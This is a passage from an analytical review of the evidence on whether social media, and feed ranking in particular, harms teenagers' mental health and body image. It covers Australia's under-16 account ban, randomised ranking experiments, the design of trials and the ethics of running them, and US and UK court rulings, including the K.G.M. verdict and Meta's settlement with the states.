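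The estimated effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges is about 40% larger than the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. The two aren't closely comparable, because the app and its users had changed enormously by then. Facebook's arrival also changed social life for everyone at a college, including students who never joined, whereas an adult who deactivates an account does so alone while their friends continue to share jokes and make plans on the app.

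Suppose that an app lowers a teenager's mood by 0.15 SD, but being the only one in the class without it lowers their mood by 0.10 SD. Leaving alone would improve their mood by 0.05 SD. If the whole class left, they would gain the full 0.15 SD. Experiments on individuals could therefore understate what a group would gain by leaving together. They could also miss something the group would lose, because someone who leaves alone can still hear the news from friends who stayed. Participants in the election study could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp.

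### Australia's ban

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Children who keep an account face no penalty. The law applies to a whole age group, so only if children do leave could it show what happens when friends leave together.

Many children didn't intend to stop using social media when the ban began. In the weeks before it, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 children aged 10 to 15 for *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*. Of the 245 social media users who described their plans, 60 planned to stop completely, 84 planned to continue without an account, and 86 planned to find a way to keep one. The other 15 were about to turn 16. Children with more symptoms of anxiety or depression were neither more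 nor less likely to plan to comply.

Three surveys have since measured what children did. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed the same children before the ban and about three months after it for *Early days, early insights* (2026). Barnes, Hall and colleagues did the same with a smaller group in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026). A third study, described in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), compared teenagers surveyed in July 2026 with a different group surveyed in February 2024.

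| Survey | Participants | How many stayed online |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 42.1% had an account on a restricted platform, down from 52.4%; 81.5% used one, down from 85.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 when the ban began | More than 85% of under-16s used a restricted platform |
| Study reported by Xinhua | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 | 105 (77%) kept or created an account; 57 lost at least one |

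In eSafety's sample, for every five children who had an account before the ban, about four had one afterwards. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. About 18% said a platform had wrongly estimated their age. Most of the children who used restricted platforms without their own account could do so legally, since the law restricts accounts and not viewing.

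Barnes and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the law by comparing teenagers just below and just above 16. The two groups are nearly the same age, but the law applies only to the younger one, so an effective ban should produce a jump in social media use at 16. The researchers found no clear jump, but they had designed the study to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

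The data show signs of a smaller effect. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds who used social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while among those over 16 it rose from 80% to 89%. The comparison around the 16th birthday would also miss any effect that spreads between friends. If a 16-year-old uses Snapchat less because their 15-year-old friends have left, the difference between the two ages shrinks even though the ban has reduced use at both.

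So far, the ban has had no measurable effect on how children feel. In eSafety's survey, self-esteem, psychological distress, wellbeing and sleep quality were all about the same three months later. When eSafety asked the children how the law had affected them, 65.4% said it had no impact, 19.9% said the impact was negative and 11.5% said it was positive. Before the ban, 43.8% had expected a negative impact.

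These results are weak evidence about whether leaving social media helps. Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points, so if every child who lost their accounts gained 0.1 SD, roughly what young women gained from leaving Instagram, the average child would have gained only 0.01 SD. A survey of this size could not reliably detect a change much smaller than 0.1 SD. There was also no comparison group, and the first survey was around the start of the summer holidays, while the second was during the school year.

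Children also used messaging apps and video games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which isn't on eSafety's list of restricted platforms, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Pinterest recommends posts too, including the harmful ones in the recovery test described earlier. The share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which could make it harder for them to notice a child in trouble.

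Whether friends leave too can affect how excluded a child feels. One teenager told eSafety they felt "kinda left out" because friends still had Instagram, and thought it unfair to miss out by following the rules. Another felt less excluded because more friends had left. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. That shift might make leaving easier, but eSafety notes that publicity about the law, rather than the removal of accounts, could have caused it.

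Children can also lose things they value when they leave. Jeff Hancock, whose Stanford laboratory is working on the evaluation with eSafety, says in Nowak's *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* (2026) that teenagers saw the ban as taking away a world they had built, including contact with teammates and grandparents. Some children in eSafety's survey said they missed group chats about sport and homework, while others were glad to spend more time with their families.

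Researchers will follow these children for longer. Barnes and colleagues planned another survey for December 2026, and eSafety intends to continue until late 2027. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-wave study of mental health before and after the ban. If platforms begin to enforce the age limit, researchers could compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. But the children who keep their accounts may already differ from the others, because they are more determined to stay or have parents who help them.

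## Can the harm be traced to the design of the feed?

When people leave Instagram, or a law removes their accounts, they lose every part of the app at once. The claim that the feed's design harms them is narrower. It means that they would be better off if the same company selected or presented the same pool of posts differently. This compares two feeds, so the claim means little until someone specifies the other feed.

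Suppose a girl follows several fitness accounts, and posts about appearance make up 10% of her usual ranked feed. They would make up 15% of a newest-first feed, because those accounts post often, and 5% of a feed that limits such posts. If these posts make her feel worse, the ranked feed is better for her than the newest-first feed but worse than the limited one.

The answer also depends on who the users are, how long researchers follow them and what they measure. Adults may respond differently from 13-year-olds who already dislike their bodies. An improvement in mood may disappear within a month. A new ranking could also reduce body dissatisfaction without changing general wellbeing. One question precise enough to test is whether limiting appearance posts to 5% of the feed, compared with keeping the current ranking, reduces body dissatisfaction a year later among girls aged 13 to 15 who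 use Instagram every day.

### Platform, content, ranking and features

At least four things could be responsible when someone feels worse after using an app, and each needs a different experiment:

| Possible cause | What researchers change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether people use the app at all | People's other apps and activities remain available |
| Content | Which posts people see | The length and setting of the session |
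| Ranking | How the system selects and orders posts | The app, its features and the pool of posts |
| Features | Endless scrolling, like counts and so on | The app and its ranking |

Evidence that content causes harm is often presented as evidence that the design of the feed does. In a laboratory, fitness videos made men less satisfied with their nutrition, but researchers had chosen the videos, so the result concerns content. Pictures of thin models in the mass media were making women feel worse about their bodies before any recommender system selected such pictures.

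The causes also interact. If a new ranking moves a dieting video from fifth place to fiftieth, the user never sees it in a feed that ends after 20 posts, but with endless scrolling they see it later the same evening. The effect of the ranking therefore depends on the scrolling, and neither accounts for a fixed share of the harm.

Users can't easily tell these causes apart based on their own experience. Milton and colleagues describe research in which people blamed particular interface features for making them feel worse and believed they had no control over the feed. The participants' reports show that something about the app bothered them, but not whether it was the ranking, because they had never used the same app with only the ranking changed.

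### Two worlds with the same numbers

In Meta's study of teenagers, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by those who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of what the rest saw. Two very different situations could produce these figures, and each can be illustrated with a group of 1,000 teenagers.

In world A, 200 of the teenagers already feel bad about their bodies. They linger on posts about bodies, so the feed shows them more, but the posts don't affect how they feel. In world B, nobody feels bad at first. The feed shows more posts about bodies to 200 teenagers picked at random, and the posts make them feel bad.

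| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who feel bad | 200 | 200 |
| Share of such posts in their feeds | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Share in the other 800 feeds | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Teenagers who would feel bad if everyone's share were 3.3% | 200 | 0 |

Researchers who surveyed these teenagers and examined their feeds would see only the first three rows, which are the same in both worlds. Changing the feed would help 200 teenagers in world B and nobody in world A. A larger survey wouldn't show the researchers which world they were in, because a million teenagers could produce the same percentages in either one.

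A randomised experiment would distinguish world A from world B. If researchers picked 500 of the 1,000 at random and held their share at 3.3% from the start, about 100 of those 500 would feel bad in world A and none in world B. In both worlds, about 100 of the other 500 would feel bad.

The same problem affects studies in which users choose their own feed. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared 81,345 people who had engaged with the News feed on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, with 83,711 who hadn't. The study matched people who, judging by their earlier characteristics, had seemed about equally likely to encounter news. Afterwards, the news group's posts contained more language typical of depression, stress and anxiety, but less language typical of loneliness.

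Matching can account only for differences that show up in the data, so these effects may not be causal, though Pal and colleagues describe them that way. Someone might turn to the news because they became anxious about the world that week, which their earlier posts wouldn't reveal. The measure of mental health is also uncertain because software inferred it from people's words. A person who comments calmly on a war or a recession may use many of the same words as someone who is distressed.

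### When exposure and distress feed each other

Among real teenagers, distress probably leads to exposure and exposure adds to distress. Researchers often try to account for reverse causation by comparing people who were equally distressed to begin with, but this adjustment can mislead when distress and exposure affect each other.

Suppose that a month with a heavy dose of appearance posts adds 10 points to a girl's score on a distress scale, and that half of any distress remains a month later. Two heavy months then leave her 15 points worse off:

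10 (from the second month) + 5 (left over from the first) = 15

Suppose also that distress makes her linger on such posts, so that a bad month makes the next month's feed more likely to be heavy. Researchers who ignored this would blame the feed for distress that was already there. If they instead compare girls who were equally distressed at the start of the second month, they correctly find that the second month's feed added 10 points. But they miss the 5 points added by the first month's feed, because it added them by raising the same distress that the comparison holds equal.

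The gap widens with time. After many months of heavy use, the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points, while the adjusted comparison still gives 10.

Adjusting for earlier distress can also leave the estimate of harm too high. If classmates start bullying a girl between two surveys, adjusting for her distress at the first survey doesn't account for the bullying, and the distress it causes is attributed to the dieting videos she then watches. Studies with annual surveys, including the one by Nagata and colleagues, are prone to both errors, and their results don't show which is larger.

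Statisticians have methods for cases where exposure and distress affect each other. One gives more weight to people whose exposure was unusual for someone with their history, such as a distressed girl whose feed stayed lighthearted. These methods work only if researchers have measured everything important that affects both exposure and distress, and measured it often enough. Assigning exposure at random avoids that requirement.

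### Rankings that change momentary feelings

A few research teams have compared or changed rankings directly, mostly to study politics. Some of them also asked about emotions.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed made readers 0.27 SD angrier than tweets from the newest-first feed. They also made readers more anxious (0.12 SD), sadder (0.09 SD) and happier (0.12 SD). Engagement-based ranking seems to favour tweets that provoke any strong feeling, though the effect on anger was the largest.

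This comparison covers a single moment. The researchers acknowledge that it also misses any influence the ranking has on what creators write, because that influence would affect both feeds.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment that changed people's feeds as they used X. A browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages as they load, moved posts up or down the feed if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The experiment involved 1,256 people and ran for ten days before the 2024 US presidential election (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Reranking Social Media Feeds*).

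People whose feeds contained fewer of these posts reported less anger (by 5.1 points) and sadness (by 3.7 points) while scrolling, while those whose feeds contained more of them reported more anger (by 5.1 points) and sadness (by 4.4 points). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because opposite changes to the ranking had opposite effects of about the same size. People whose feeds were changed opened X about as often as the control group did, so the difference probably came from what they saw and not from how much they used the app.

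This is the best evidence so far that ranking alone can change how people feel while they use a feed. But feelings of calm and excitement didn't change. The researchers detected no emotional effects after the experiment ended, and they think the effects were short-lived. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment with physique or dieting videos, although the method would need little more than different software to recognise the posts.

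### Switching to newest first

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

The experiment was about politics, so its results aren't evidence about body image. A repeat with a mental health questionnaire would also be hard to interpret, because a newest-first feed changes both what people see and how long they stay. If teenagers felt better after the switch, the reason might be different posts, less time on the app, or both.

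Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did measure wellbeing in an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the study could test both switching the ranking on and switching it off. Each group that switched was compared with users who had started on the same feed and kept it.

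| Switch | Change in wellbeing | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking on | −0.033 SD | −0.10 to +0.04 SD |
| Ranking off | −0.010 SD | −0.05 to +0.03 SD |

Wellbeing declined very slightly both when the ranking was switched on and when it was switched off, and both changes were well within what chance would produce. If ranking made people unhappy, switching it off should have improved their wellbeing. Switching it on shifted people's attitudes on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. An effect that large on wellbeing would lie just outside the confidence interval, which is calculated from the published estimate and its p-value.

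The political result shows why switching a ranking off doesn't simply reverse the effect of switching it on. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. If they had gone back to their newest-first feeds, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts, and their attitudes didn't change.

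Something similar could happen with body image. A teenager who followed 30 fitness influencers because the feed recommended them would still see all 30 in a newest-first feed. An experiment that switched off her ranking could therefore find no benefit even if the ranking had created the problem. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the newest-first feed may also differ in personality from those who hadn't, which could explain part of the asymmetry. The cleanest test would begin with new users, before ranking has influenced whom they follow.

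### Five alternative rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test of ranking. The researchers tested three entries from a competition among research teams to design better feeds, along with two rankings of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X when they used a computer. The alternative rankings began on different dates in September and October. The analysis covers 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings.

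All five rankings were designed to reduce hostility between political parties or to keep people better informed. Two reordered the posts the platform had already selected, moving them on average by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three inserted posts from elsewhere.

Stray and colleagues measured mental health with the WHO-5, a short questionnaire from the World Health Organization. It asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days have been filled with things that interest them. They also asked about experiences on each platform, including whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or come across something that affected them badly. Positive numbers in this table are improvements, in SD:

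| Ranking | What it did | Wellbeing | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | +0.003 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | +0.013 | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties would value | −0.013 | −0.010 |
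| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.016 | −0.068 |
| All five together | | −0.003 | −0.038 |

None of the wellbeing results is distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for all five rankings together runs from −0.040 to +0.034 SD. At face value, that rules out an average benefit as large as the 0.060 SD that people gained from leaving Facebook. Men and women didn't respond in clearly different ways.

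Users' experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, and the pooled result is unlikely to be due to chance. Only Add News and Challenging Stereotypes had clear effects of their own. Both rankings added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have valued. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own summary, suggests that news about the other party may be depressing, and that the team hadn't tested its rankings on users beforehand.

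The project did achieve its main aim of reducing hostility between supporters of the two parties, which fell by 0.027 SD. The rankings therefore changed the feeds enough to have some measurable effect on people.

The extension also showed people a question in their feed once a week. One question was whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. The alternative rankings had no detectable effect on the answers, but the study collected only 2,297 of them in total, too few to contradict the temporary changes in anger and sadness in the ten-day experiment on X.

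### How much do these results rule out?

Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that modest changes to the political posts people see on a computer, or seven weeks of using X without a ranked feed, have little effect on the average adult's wellbeing. They are much weaker evidence about how a feed affects a teenager who watches physique videos on a phone.

The size of the change is one reason. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent an average of only 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites with the extension running. About half of them said that they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. For these people, the experiment probably changed less than a tenth of what they saw. If the effect of a ranking grew in proportion to the time people spent with it, the interval for changing the whole 90 minutes would be more than ten times as wide:

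90 / 8.5 ≈ 10.6

If the effect grew proportionally, the interval for someone's entire feed would run from roughly −0.4 to +0.4 SD, which includes effects larger than those of most psychological programmes. This assumption is crude, but it shows that we can infer little from the narrow published interval about the effect of an entire feed.

The rankings targeted political hostility, and none was designed to reduce posts about bodies or diets. The software could only assess posts with text, so any photo or video without a caption, such as a before-and-after picture, stayed where the platform had put it. The experiment also didn't include Instagram or TikTok, where most of the concern lies.

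Another limitation is that neither experiment included a scale of body dissatisfaction or eating disorder symptoms. A man could answer the WHO-5's five questions about general wellbeing the same way every month while growing more preoccupied with his muscles. Gauthier and colleagues also measured general wellbeing.

Neither the X experiment nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge included minors, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50 years old. If the link between social media and depression is strongest in early adolescence, as some long-term studies suggest, results from adults could miss most of the harm.

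Finally, as in the experiments on leaving an app, an average near zero could hide a large benefit for a few people.

Because of these gaps, the experiments give little reason to become more or less confident that ranking harms body image.

### The missing trial

A randomized trial would answer the question. Researchers would recruit teenagers and adults as they joined Instagram or TikTok and assign each person to either the usual ranking or one that limits posts about appearance and dieting. Everyone would keep the same app, on their own phones. Researchers would measure body dissatisfaction, mood and eating disorder symptoms every few months for at least a year, and clinicians would interview those with high scores.

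A larger version could separate the effects of ranking from those of features such as like counts. Piccardi and colleagues explain that researchers can change the like count shown on a post without moving the post. One group would have the usual feed, a second would have the limit on appearance posts, a third would see no like counts, and a fourth would have both changes. Comparing the groups would show whether like counts are harmful on their own and whether they make appearance posts more harmful.

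The trial would have to be large, because eating disorders are uncommon. If 2% of participants would develop one during the study under the usual ranking, and the new ranking would prevent one in five of those cases, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they recruited only high-risk teenagers, 10% of whom would develop an eating disorder under the usual ranking, they would need about 3,200 in each group.

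Few academics could recruit 35,000 people on their own. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to get 9,386 participants. At the same rate, recruiting 35,000 would require screening more than 900,000. A platform could do this much more easily. Meta tested a change to Reels on over 10 million users, and it has already linked teenagers' survey answers to records of what they saw.

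Independent researchers also face technical limits. Browser extensions don't work inside phone apps, and even on a computer they usually receive only the posts the platform has already selected. According to Piccardi and colleagues, this makes it easier to move posts down or remove them than to promote better ones, which may never have reached the user's browser. An extension could therefore hide dieting posts, but the replacements would come from further down the same ranked list.

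When researchers work with a platform, the company controls the data, has an interest in the result, and can change its ranking halfway through the study. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, which protected their independence but left them with a smaller sample. They also had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used.

### Ethics

To test whether a feed's design harms girls with anorexia, researchers can give a random half of a group a gentler feed and leave the rest with their usual one. This avoids the ethical problem of sending some of them extra dieting videos, because nobody would see more harmful material than they would have seen anyway.

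The trial could still underestimate the harm. A researcher who learns that a 14-year-old has stopped eating has to get her help, whichever group she is in, and this makes both groups healthier and shrinks the difference between them. Parents would also have to consent, and those who do may supervise their children more closely than other parents, so the trial could miss the children with the worst feeds.

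Platforms already routinely test changes to their rankings on large numbers of people, including the change to Reels. Ethical objections to a trial can be weighed against that practice, since the trial would add a questionnaire about body image to measure harm.

### Friends and creators

On social media, one person's feed affects other people, which violates an assumption of trials that randomly assign individuals. If a girl with the gentler feed stops sharing workout videos, her friends in the other group see fewer of them too. This makes the two groups more alike, so the trial understates the effect of changing the feed for everyone.

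Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, studied effects on a whole network. They fitted a model to retweets in the Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, then simulated a newest-first feed for everyone. Under that feed, users' attention spread across more politicians and news outlets, and different outlets' audiences overlapped more. An experiment that compares individuals' attitudes isn't designed to detect either change.

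The simulation covers political news and does not measure mood, but it shows that finding no effect on individuals is separate from finding no effect on the network. It assumes that the number of posts by politicians and news outlets does not change with the ranking. Real creators would respond to a new ranking, so even this model leaves out one of the main ways a feed could affect what people see.

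Researchers could deal with friends by randomly assigning whole schools. The price is a larger sample, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. With 100 participants per school and a correlation of only .02 between schoolmates, the number of people required roughly triples:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 3

It is harder to test how creators would respond to a new ranking. A fitness influencer with followers in 40 countries won't film different videos just because a few hundred schools have a new ranking. A platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language, and researchers would then be comparing a few countries that also differ in schools, laws and economies.

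### What donated records and mood surveys could show

Researchers could make progress without any platform's help by combining two existing methods. Participants would donate their feed records and, several times a day, answer a few questions on their phones about their mood and how they felt about their bodies. The records would show when they watched each video, so researchers could see what someone had watched in the hour before each answer.

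These data would show the order of events. In world A, a teenager feels worse before the share of appearance posts rises, while in world B the share rises first. In a loop, researchers would see both orders and could estimate how strong each direction is over hours and days. Annual surveys are too far apart for this. Repeated answers would also show whether a few people react strongly while most don't react at all, which a single average can't.

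Feeling worse after watching a video doesn't prove that the video was the cause. A quarrel at lunch could lead a boy to watch physique videos at two o'clock and still be bothering him at three. But when a system tries out new videos on users, it creates some variation in what they see that has little to do with their mood. A girl might by chance get five fitness videos this way on Tuesday and none on Wednesday. If she consistently felt worse after days like Tuesday, her own interests would be unlikely to explain it.

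To use this variation properly, researchers would need to know which videos came from exploration and how the system picked them. Outsiders can only guess, as Vombatkere and colleagues did when they estimated how much of TikTok's feed exploited users' known interests. A platform could provide this information by adding a label to the records that users download.

A change to the ranking could also serve as a natural experiment. If a platform announced that it would recommend fewer videos about weight loss from a certain date, researchers already studying a group of users could check whether those users saw fewer of the videos and whether their body dissatisfaction then fell. The researchers would need a comparison group that the change didn't affect, such as users in another country, because exams or the start of summer could alter mood at the same time.

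Asking people about their bodies five times a day might make them think about their bodies more, a problem Blackburn and Hogg suspected after asking only twice. Researchers could measure this effect by asking some participants only about mood. Donors would also still be volunteers, and each would have experienced only one feed. Their records could show that worse days follow certain videos, but not how the donors would have felt after a year with a different ranking.

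## What have courts and regulators decided?

Nobody has run the experiment that would show whether a different ranking prevents depression or eating disorders, but courts have had to rule anyway. A judge or jury has to decide for one side, even when a researcher could call the evidence inconclusive and collect more.

### Proving cause in court

In most civil cases, claimants win if their account is more likely than not to be true. Researchers conventionally want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, and even then they look for other studies that agree.

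The legal test of cause is also easier to meet than the scientific one. In California, someone who sues for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) has to show that it was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The negligence must have contributed more than trivially, but it needn't be the only cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026). A girl whose depression came from abuse, bullying and Instagram together could win her case, though a researcher would want to know how much each had contributed.

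Most of these cases also concern one person. Someone an app badly harmed could deserve to win in court even if the app's average effect is negligible, so a verdict for one person wouldn't show how many others the app had harmed.

Population studies can still help to decide an individual case. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, American lawyers often use this calculation:

probability that exposure caused the illness = (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed) / risk if exposed

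In the earlier illustration, 13% of the heaviest social media users were depressed, compared with 7% of the lightest. That implies a 46% probability (6 / 13) that social media caused a heavy user's depression, just too low for a claimant to win on statistics alone. Among British 14-year-old girls, the heaviest users were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as the lightest, which implies a probability of 62%. Both figures assume that social media caused the whole difference, which is the point in dispute. A jury also hears about the claimant's own life, which can raise or lower the probability.

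American claimants must also overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. They therefore argue that the platform's design harmed them, whatever the posts contained.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022, the coroner at her inquest concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from "depression and the negative effects of on-line content". An English inquest establishes how someone died but can't hold anyone legally liable.

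In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote that the platforms' algorithms had at times led to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly hadn't asked for. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged young people from talking to those who might have helped. He thought it likely that this material had worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

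Walker found that a recommender system had affected what one girl saw and that the material had harmed her. But she was already depressed, "more than minimal" is a low threshold, and he didn't have to decide whether she would have lived if her feeds had been different. The posts concerned self-harm, suicide and depression, so the inquest is weak evidence about the effects of fitness or dieting videos.

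Walker couldn't order any changes. He recommended that the government consider an independent regulator, separate platforms for adults and children, age checks and a review of how platforms use algorithms. He sent the report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, and they had 56 days to say what they would do or why they would do nothing.

### Two American juries

On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. State investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, so its verdict has little bearing on how feeds affect self-image.

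A day later, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had used the platforms compulsively from the age of six. She said they had caused her anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions, which amount to these:

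1. Was Meta negligent in how it designed or ran Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Should Meta have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors?
4. Should it have known that users wouldn't realise this?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have warned them?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

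The jurors answered yes to all seven questions and to the same questions about YouTube. Ten of the 12 agreed on every answer, according to Good Morning America (2026), and California requires only nine jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million to punish the companies.

K.G.M. had named algorithmic recommendations among the causes of her compulsive use. But the legal scholar Calvert (2026) points out in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* that, because of Section 230, the jurors' instructions ruled out holding either company liable for recommending other people's posts. The jurors could consider only other aspects of the design, such as endless scrolling on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube. The verdict therefore concerns those features and does not prove that ranking harmed K.G.M.

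In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed the case to go to a jury. Her ruling, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), cites K.G.M.'s testimony that endless scrolling had harmed her and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. It also cites an expert's opinion that such features can cause this kind of harm. K.G.M.'s testimony, like other users' accounts, can't show how much of the harm came from those features rather than from the posts.

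In June 2026, Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". In law, substantial evidence means enough for the jury to reach its conclusion, but not necessarily enough to require a different jury to agree.

### New Mexico's second ruling

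In the second phase of the New Mexico case, a judge sitting without a jury considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable harm to the public at large. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to change its apps and pay a further $567 million, which will go towards support, awareness and prevention. According to *Meta fined $567 million for failing to protect teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), Biedscheid said that New Mexico was in a youth mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause".

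Of these decisions, this one comes closest to Haidt and Rausch's claim that social media has damaged a generation's mental health. But Biedscheid's phrase leaves open how much damage Meta did. It would apply whether Meta was responsible for a tenth of the crisis or half of it. The ruling also adds no data to the dispute over national trends. Meta said it would appeal.

### Meta's settlement with the states

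Later that month, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. They accused it of designing features that kept minors hooked, despite its own researchers' warnings of harm. The jury was only advisory, and the judge was to make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August, before the judge had ruled. The trial had opened eight days earlier, and Adam Mosseri had testified the day before. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish whether Instagram harms teenagers.

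Only $12 billion of Meta's settlement money is guaranteed. About $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap coming under similar restrictions and making comparable payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). If that happens, Meta also has to tighten its limits on teenagers' use. The states therefore have a large financial incentive to pursue Meta's rivals.

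Reports differ on who signed the Meta settlement. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, 51 in all. Texas probably explains the difference because it reached a separate agreement, which brings the possible settlement total to about $18 billion. New Mexico and Florida stayed out.

These terms affect what teenagers see or how long they can use the apps:

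| Subject | What Meta agreed to do for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Feed | Offer a newest-first home feed without personalisation, which they have to switch on |
| Likes | Hide the number of likes and reactions by default |
| Filters | Remove certain "cosmetic procedure" filters |
| Time | Set a limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift, and restrict access and notifications at night |
| Autoplay | Turn it off by default |
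| Age checks | Distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults within a year |
| Oversight | Give an independent auditor access to staff, systems and raw data |

The personalised feed remains the default. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that this was a missed opportunity, because few users change their settings. The settlement also does not restrict endless scrolling, though it was a central feature in the Los Angeles case.

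Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. Independent researchers might then be unable to use the data to find out whether the changes reduce harm.

### Appeals and unfinished cases

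The settlement needed court approval and doesn't affect claims by individuals or school districts. More than 3,000 individual complaints against the four companies were pending in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). Over 1,600 school districts have also sued.

Meta and YouTube both appealed the K.G.M. verdict in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*). A central issue is likely to be whether Section 230 should have stopped the case before trial. If the companies win on that point, a court could overturn the verdict without deciding whether the jury was right about what caused K.G.M.'s illness.

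The next test cases ended without verdicts:

- Breathitt County, a school district in Kentucky, settled in May, shortly before its trial.
- A Florida boy known as R.K.C. settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, according to the Daily Journal.
- Two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B. reached settlements with all four companies. Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October and Snap on 2 November.

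These outcomes are weak evidence about whether the platforms caused harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make embarrassing documents public. A claimant may also drop a sound case to avoid the ordeal of a trial.

### Did the verdicts outrun the science?

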